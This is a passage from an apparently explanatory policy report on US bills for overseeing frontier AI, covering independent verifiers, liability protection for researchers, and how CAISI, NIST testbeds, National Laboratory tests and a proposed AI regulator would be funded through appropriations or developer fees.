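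The FRONTIER Act would also require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for verifiers. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the reports would cover the verifiers' independence from the AI industry and ways to preserve it, among other subjects. The GAO could find patterns that are not visible in any single verifier's report, such as a tendency among developers to switch verifiers after a critical assessment. It would need to see the unredacted reports to judge whether the critical verifier had been right. The GAO can only make recommendations, so a weak market could persist for years even if the GAO described it accurately to Congress.

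If a regulator assigned the verifiers, it would stop developers from choosing lenient ones but also from rewarding good ones. The regulator would then have to measure quality well enough to replace the competition that King values. After the financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning rating agencies to mortgage securities and similar products. The commission published its study in 2012 and never adopted the system.

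A mixed arrangement might suit AI better. Each developer would choose its main verifier, and the regulator would pick a second at random to repeat part of the assessment. The main verifier would know that a rival might check its work, and only the second verifier would need access at short notice. The regulator could restrict the random selection to verifiers with the right speciality and adequate security.

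Pooled fees would make verifiers less financially dependent on individual developers. If six developers each paid $5 million a year into a fund, the fund could pay verifiers $30 million a year at fixed rates, and no single developer could cut off the income of a verifier that criticized it. Developers would still have influence if they could choose their verifiers, since a verifier that nobody picked would earn nothing, so pooling works best when someone else assigns the work. Someone also has to set the rates, and rates that are too low would attract firms that do as little as possible.

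Whether protection from liability helps or harms depends on who gets it. The FRONTIER Act's protection for licensed verifiers may draw more firms into the market, but it would remove one way of discovering poor work, since lawsuits force companies to produce documents. Independent researchers who test public models without an invitation have a better claim to protection. They may break a company's terms of use by looking for jailbreaks, and they can find faults that the developer and its chosen evaluator missed. A law could protect those who work in good faith, avoid harming users and report serious flaws privately before publishing.

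OpenAI already asks for time to fix problems before its own assessors publish, a principle it set out in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay makes sense for a jailbreak that criminals could copy, but less so for a finding that the company ignored its own alarms, since publishing that wouldn't help an attacker and the company has every reason to ask for more time. A fixed limit, perhaps with an extension that only a regulator could grant, would prevent the company from using the delay to block publication.

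Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even good access may achieve little if findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. A contract could require the board to answer each serious finding in writing before the company continues training or releases the model. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could help, covering who pays the evaluators, what they may see and how they stay independent.

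## Who pays

Developers pay for much of the private evaluation market. Testbeds, CAISI's staff and the officials who would license private verifiers need public money. Apart from fees, none of the bills would provide that money by itself.

### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. An authorization is a law that permits the programme and may name a sum for it. An appropriation is a law that provides the money. If Congress authorizes $20 million a year for a testing centre and then appropriates $8 million, the centre can spend only $8 million. If Congress appropriates nothing, the centre can exist in law but have no staff.

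The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee write authorizations for NIST, while the appropriations committees write the annual spending bills. The financial year starts on 1 October, but these bills are often late. President Trump signed the 2026 act that funds the Commerce and Energy departments on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the financial year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

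An agency can also get money without an authorization. Congress has never formally authorized CAISI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out, so CAISI's budget depends on instructions that congressional negotiators have to renew every year.

Congress can provide much less than it authorizes. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 authorized $64 million for NIST's AI work in 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million in 2025. For 2026 Congress provided $56.0 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. That is 60 per cent of the sum authorized for 2025, and less than the sum authorized for 2021 even before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is a little rough because NIST budgets separately for some related work, such as cybersecurity.

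### CAISI's budget

The statement that accompanied the 2026 act directs NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million on expanding that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. NIST could have given CAISI less than $10 million and still followed the instruction.

In April, the administration requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists an increase of about $16 million for AI and 34 new AI posts, on top of the existing 93. According to the House Science Committee, $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems, and another $5 million for research on frontier models and publishing evaluations of them. Two months after the request, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models.

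The extra money would roughly double CAISI's staff and more than quadruple what it can spend on everything else, assuming each employee costs $250,000. At that rate, its roughly 30 employees take up $7.5 million of its $10 million, leaving $2.5 million for computers, contractors and laboratories. With $27 million and 64 employees, it would have $11 million left.

The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. About two thirds of that cut comes from dropping one-off projects that members of Congress had added for 2026. But NIST's biotechnology programme would also lose a third of its money while keeping all 150 of its posts. CAISI tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, so it could end up with more testers of its own, while the biotechnology staff it could consult would have less money for their work.

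The $27 million for 2027 is still only a request, since no full-year law for that year is known. The House bill provides $725 million for NIST's research outside local projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is $119 million less than in 2026. If NIST's AI work got its full $17 million increase, which includes an adjustment for inflation, from that total, the rest of the research would lose about $136 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bills on 12 November, six weeks into the financial year.

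When spending bills are late, Congress usually passes a temporary measure that continues funding at the previous year's rates and bars new programmes. A testbed law enacted during such a period would probably have to wait for its money.

Britain and the European Union have budgeted more than the United States gives CAISI, though partly for different work.

| Body | Budget | Period | Work covered |
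|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Financial year 2026 | Evaluations, guidance and agreements with developers |
| All of NIST's AI work, including CAISI | $56.0 million | Financial year 2026 | CAISI's work plus other measurement research and standards |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | As of 2025 | Tests of advanced models, and research |
| EU Testing and Experimentation Facilities | About €220 million in total | Five years from 2023 | Tests of AI products for farming, health, manufacturing and cities |

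The British institute is the closest comparison to CAISI, because it tests many of the same models for the same dangers. It also gives research grants to outsiders, so the gap in spending on tests is probably smaller than the gap in total budgets. The EU's testbed budget is about €44 million a year, roughly half of it from national governments. It pays for trial farms and hospital equipment, which CAISI doesn't need.

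Private spending could soon exceed all of these budgets. Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest $400 million or more a year in evaluation, which is at least 40 times CAISI's 2026 budget.

### Sums in the bills

The largest sum is in the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the bill would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let the centre charge fees to licensed verifiers and large developers. CAISI would also have much more to do, because it would license the verifiers.

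A second House measure, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would write CAISI into law without giving it any power to regulate. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorizes $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. This is twice CAISI's current funding, but $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027.

Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment at the committee's June markup to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he didn't think anyone could yet tell how much CAISI would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure, but not one that could endanger the bill. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 with the figure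 still at $20 million.

The bill would also let CAISI pay up to 15 experts more than normal government rates, but no more than the vice-president's salary. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the 15-person limit but withdrew it too, according to the House Science Committee's record of the markup. At $280,000 each, the 15 experts would cost $4.2 million a year, a fifth of the authorized sum.

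The bill may not get a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

Most of the other texts leave the money for later:

| Text | Sum for testing or oversight | Fees from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Yes, from large developers and also from verifiers |
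| H.R. 9363, June 2026 | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None | Only for the cost of registration |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, February 2026 | None for CAISI or the testbeds | None for CAISI or the testbeds |
| TEST AI Act of 2025 | None known; NIST would later report what it needs | None known |
| VET AI Act of 2025 | None known | None known |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft | None known | None known |

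The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost, normally after a full committee has approved them. No committee approval or CBO estimate is known for the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act draft. When a bill names a sum, the CBO generally assumes that Congress will provide it, so an estimate for H.R. 9363 would mostly reflect the $20 million in its text. An estimate for the FRONTIER Act would be more informative, because the bill names no sum and the CBO would have to work out what the new duties would cost. The estimate would also have to consider the cost to companies, because the CBO must identify expensive duties that a bill places on the private sector.

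Estimates for the 2024 versions of the Senate bills would be a poor guide to the current versions, because the sponsors have since changed what the bills require.

### Why sponsors leave sums out

The bills' sponsors may not know how much funding is needed, as Obernolte admitted. The cost of a testing programme depends on how many models it tests and how thoroughly, and most of the bills leave those choices to officials.

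Naming a sum in the bill also gives opponents something to attack. A member who does not object to voluntary guidelines may still vote against $100 million for a new bureaucracy. House Republican leaders have discouraged bills that authorize new spending without cutting an authorization elsewhere, which may be part of what worried Babin. Sponsors who leave out the sum postpone the argument until the appropriations committees take it up.

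Authorizing a low amount can also make it harder to get more funding later. House rules let members object to an appropriation above the authorized level, although the House often waives those rules. If H.R. 9363 became law, an opponent could cite its $20 million figure to argue against the $27 million request. A sponsor who expects costs to rise might reasonably prefer to leave the amount out of a bill rather than set a low one.

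A bill can omit the funding amount without much harm if the duty it assigns costs little to carry out. NIST could probably write the VET AI Act's voluntary guidelines with a few of its current AI staff. Omitting the amount is much riskier in a bill that creates a regulator.

### A regulator without a budget

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, creates its regulator in the list of definitions, where one entry defines the under secretary as the "Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security", whom the commerce secretary appoints. The June draft had given the corresponding work to CAISI, with $100 million a year and special hiring powers. The July bill gives the work to the new office but does not include the $100 million a year.

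Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary would have to issue rules on:

- the minimum contents of safety frameworks
- the licensing and oversight of verifiers
- which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties

The office would also need a confidential system for receiving incident reports, and another for developers' reports on catastrophic risk, by the same date. Each rule has to go through the normal federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft, accepts comments and responds to the important ones. If finding an under secretary and a few lawyers took 90 days, and the public had 45 days to comment, the office would have 45 days left to draft and revise the rules.

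The commerce secretary couldn't simply take the money from another programme, because federal officials may not spend more than Congress has appropriated or use money for a purpose other than the one Congress chose. The secretary might be able to lend the office some staff or ask Congress for permission to move funds. Either way, other work would suffer, and CAISI's few experts would be obvious candidates to lend.

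A similar problem arose with a January 2021 law that required millions of American companies to report who owned them. Congress gave the Treasury's financial crimes office a year to write the reporting rule. The office published it in September 2022, about nine months late, after its acting director told Congress that the office lacked the staff and money to meet its deadlines.

A funding shortage would weaken some parts of the FRONTIER Act more than others. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks and hire auditors within a year even if the new office wasn't operating, and they would pay the auditors themselves. But the largest developers' duty to hire a licensed verifier can't start until the office has issued a licence, so a lack of staff could postpone it indefinitely, leaving compliance audits but no adequacy assessments.

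Starting a year after enactment, the registration requirement would bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model unless they had filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The under secretary has to prescribe the form and set the fee. If the office had done neither by then, every large developer would be breaking the law as written and would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. A court would be very unlikely to punish a company for failing to file a form that didn't exist, so the requirement would probably have no effect.

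The omission may be temporary. Sponsors often add an authorization during markup, and the Commerce Department could ask for money once the bill had passed. But the 180-day deadline for the rules would run from enactment. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due on 28 August, but the first regular opportunity for new money would be the fiscal year starting on 1 October.

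### Paying the National Laboratories

Under section 104 of the U.S. Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, NIST must reimburse the National Laboratories for any help they give it. NIST therefore pays for the staff time, computing or facilities it uses.

If NIST ordered the classified chemical weapons test of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, the test would cost $600,000. Four scientists working for ten weeks at $10,000 each per week would cost $400,000. Computing would cost $150,000, for 50,000 hours on AI chips at $3 an hour, and security and administration would add $50,000.

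1. NIST and the laboratory sign an agreement that sets out the work, the schedule and the price.
2. NIST reserves $600,000 from its own appropriation. If CAISI's share has to cover this, the test uses 6 per cent of the centre's 2026 budget.
3. The laboratory runs the test and charges NIST for it.
4. NIST includes the agreement in a report to Congress, due a year after enactment, which must give the total value of such agreements.

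CAISI might have $2.5 million left after paying its staff, which would buy four tests like this a year and nothing else. Having to reimburse the laboratories stops Commerce from treating them as a free service and gives NIST a reason to avoid wasteful tests. But it also gives NIST a reason to skip expensive tests, and tests of whether AI systems can help people develop weapons are likely to be among the most expensive.

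"The Secretary" may waive reimbursement if this is necessary or appropriate for the Commerce Department's missions. The section doesn't specify which secretary, and section 102 uses the same word for the energy secretary. The reference to Commerce's missions suggests the commerce secretary, and Trahan's office says the matching waiver in the House draft belongs to that secretary. If so, the commerce secretary would decide whether the Energy Department bears the cost, and a waiver would save Commerce money.

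If Commerce waived the $600,000 for Heron, the laboratory would have to pay its scientists from the Energy Department's budget. But under section 104, nothing in this part of the bill lets Commerce use the "monetary resources" of the Energy Department or its laboratories. On a strict reading, this rules out free tests. On a looser reading, the limit covers only cash, and Commerce may still accept free staff time and computing. The looser reading is more plausible because the strict one would make the waiver almost useless. Congress could settle the question by stating who pays after a waiver.

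A laboratory doesn't have to help under either reading. Section 102 lets the programme's two leaders use the laboratories' resources but doesn't give Commerce a right to them, so even after a waiver the energy secretary could refuse help on the grounds that the scientists were unavailable.

If the Energy Department ordered the test itself, the department's own budget would pay instead. The bill's reimbursement rule applies to resources provided to NIST, the National Science Foundation and "other applicable entities", and a test that the department runs on its own account doesn't fit that description. Because the department would run the testbed programme jointly with NIST, the two could have a long dispute over which of them had ordered a test.

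Congress might not see the full cost. The report must give the total for reimbursable agreements, but it doesn't have to put a value on work that laboratories do for free. If half the tests ran under waivers, the programme could look half as expensive as it was. Requiring NIST to list waived costs would fix this.

### Fees from developers

Fees could reduce the need for appropriations by having the companies that create the risk, rather than taxpayers, pay for supervision. The regulator's income could also grow with the industry. The regulator could keep working when a spending bill was late if the law let it spend the fees directly.

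The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of administering registration. Suppose the office needs $30 million a year and spends $500,000 of it on registration. If ten developers register, each would pay $50,000, and Congress would still have to provide the other $29.5 million.

The office might not be able to keep the $500,000. Federal officials generally have to turn over the money they collect to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft spending bill for 2027, would exempt another Commerce agency, the International Trade Administration, from that rule, letting it keep and use $12 million in fees. The FRONTIER Act's fee clause has no such exemption.

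Fines would be a worse source of money. They normally go to the Treasury too, and an office that depended on them would have a reason to look for violations. Revenue from fines is also unpredictable. A federal fund for crime victims relies largely on criminal fines, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes continuing concern about whether that fund can keep supporting victims.

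The best-known American fee system is at the Food and Drug Administration. Drug companies have paid the agency to review new medicines since 1992, and the fees now cover roughly two thirds of the cost of those reviews. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers, and decisions became much faster. In exchange for the fees, it agreed to target deadlines for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. An AI regulator that promised fast decisions in return for fees could face the same pressure to meet deadlines.

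Dependence on a few payers is probably the greater danger for AI. Washington Mutual, a large American bank, provided 12 to 15 per cent of the income of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The regulator knew about serious problems in the bank's lending but did little to make it fix them. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish the regulator two years later. If six AI developers shared a regulator's costs equally, each would pay almost 17 per cent.

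However, banks could choose between regulators by changing their type of licence. An AI developer couldn't do that under the FRONTIER Act, so a threat to take its fees elsewhere would be less credible. It could still lobby Congress to reduce the fees.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's funding is a safer model. Congress sets the commission's budget each year, and the commission then recovers nearly all of that money through fees, mainly from the companies it regulates. A nuclear operator can't shrink the budget by refusing to pay. Congress can still cut or delay it, so this method wouldn't protect an AI regulator from a hostile majority or a late spending bill.

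Equal fees would also favour the largest companies. A $5 million share would be trivial for a developer that spends $20 billion a year on AI, but painful for one that has just crossed the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold of $1 billion over three years. A charge of 0.02 per cent of AI spending would cost the first developer $4 million a year and the second about $67,000.

Fees are a poor fit for voluntary testing. A company may decline a test if it has to pay $600,000 for a result that could show its model helps with chemical weapons. Free tests subsidize the developer, but they also give the government access to a model it couldn't otherwise examine. It makes more sense to charge for licences and registration, which companies need to operate, and to fund voluntary tests through appropriations.

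Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers start paying fees a year after enactment, but the rules are due after 180 days. Even with a broader fee, the office would need an appropriation to get started, or a Treasury loan that it could repay from later fees.
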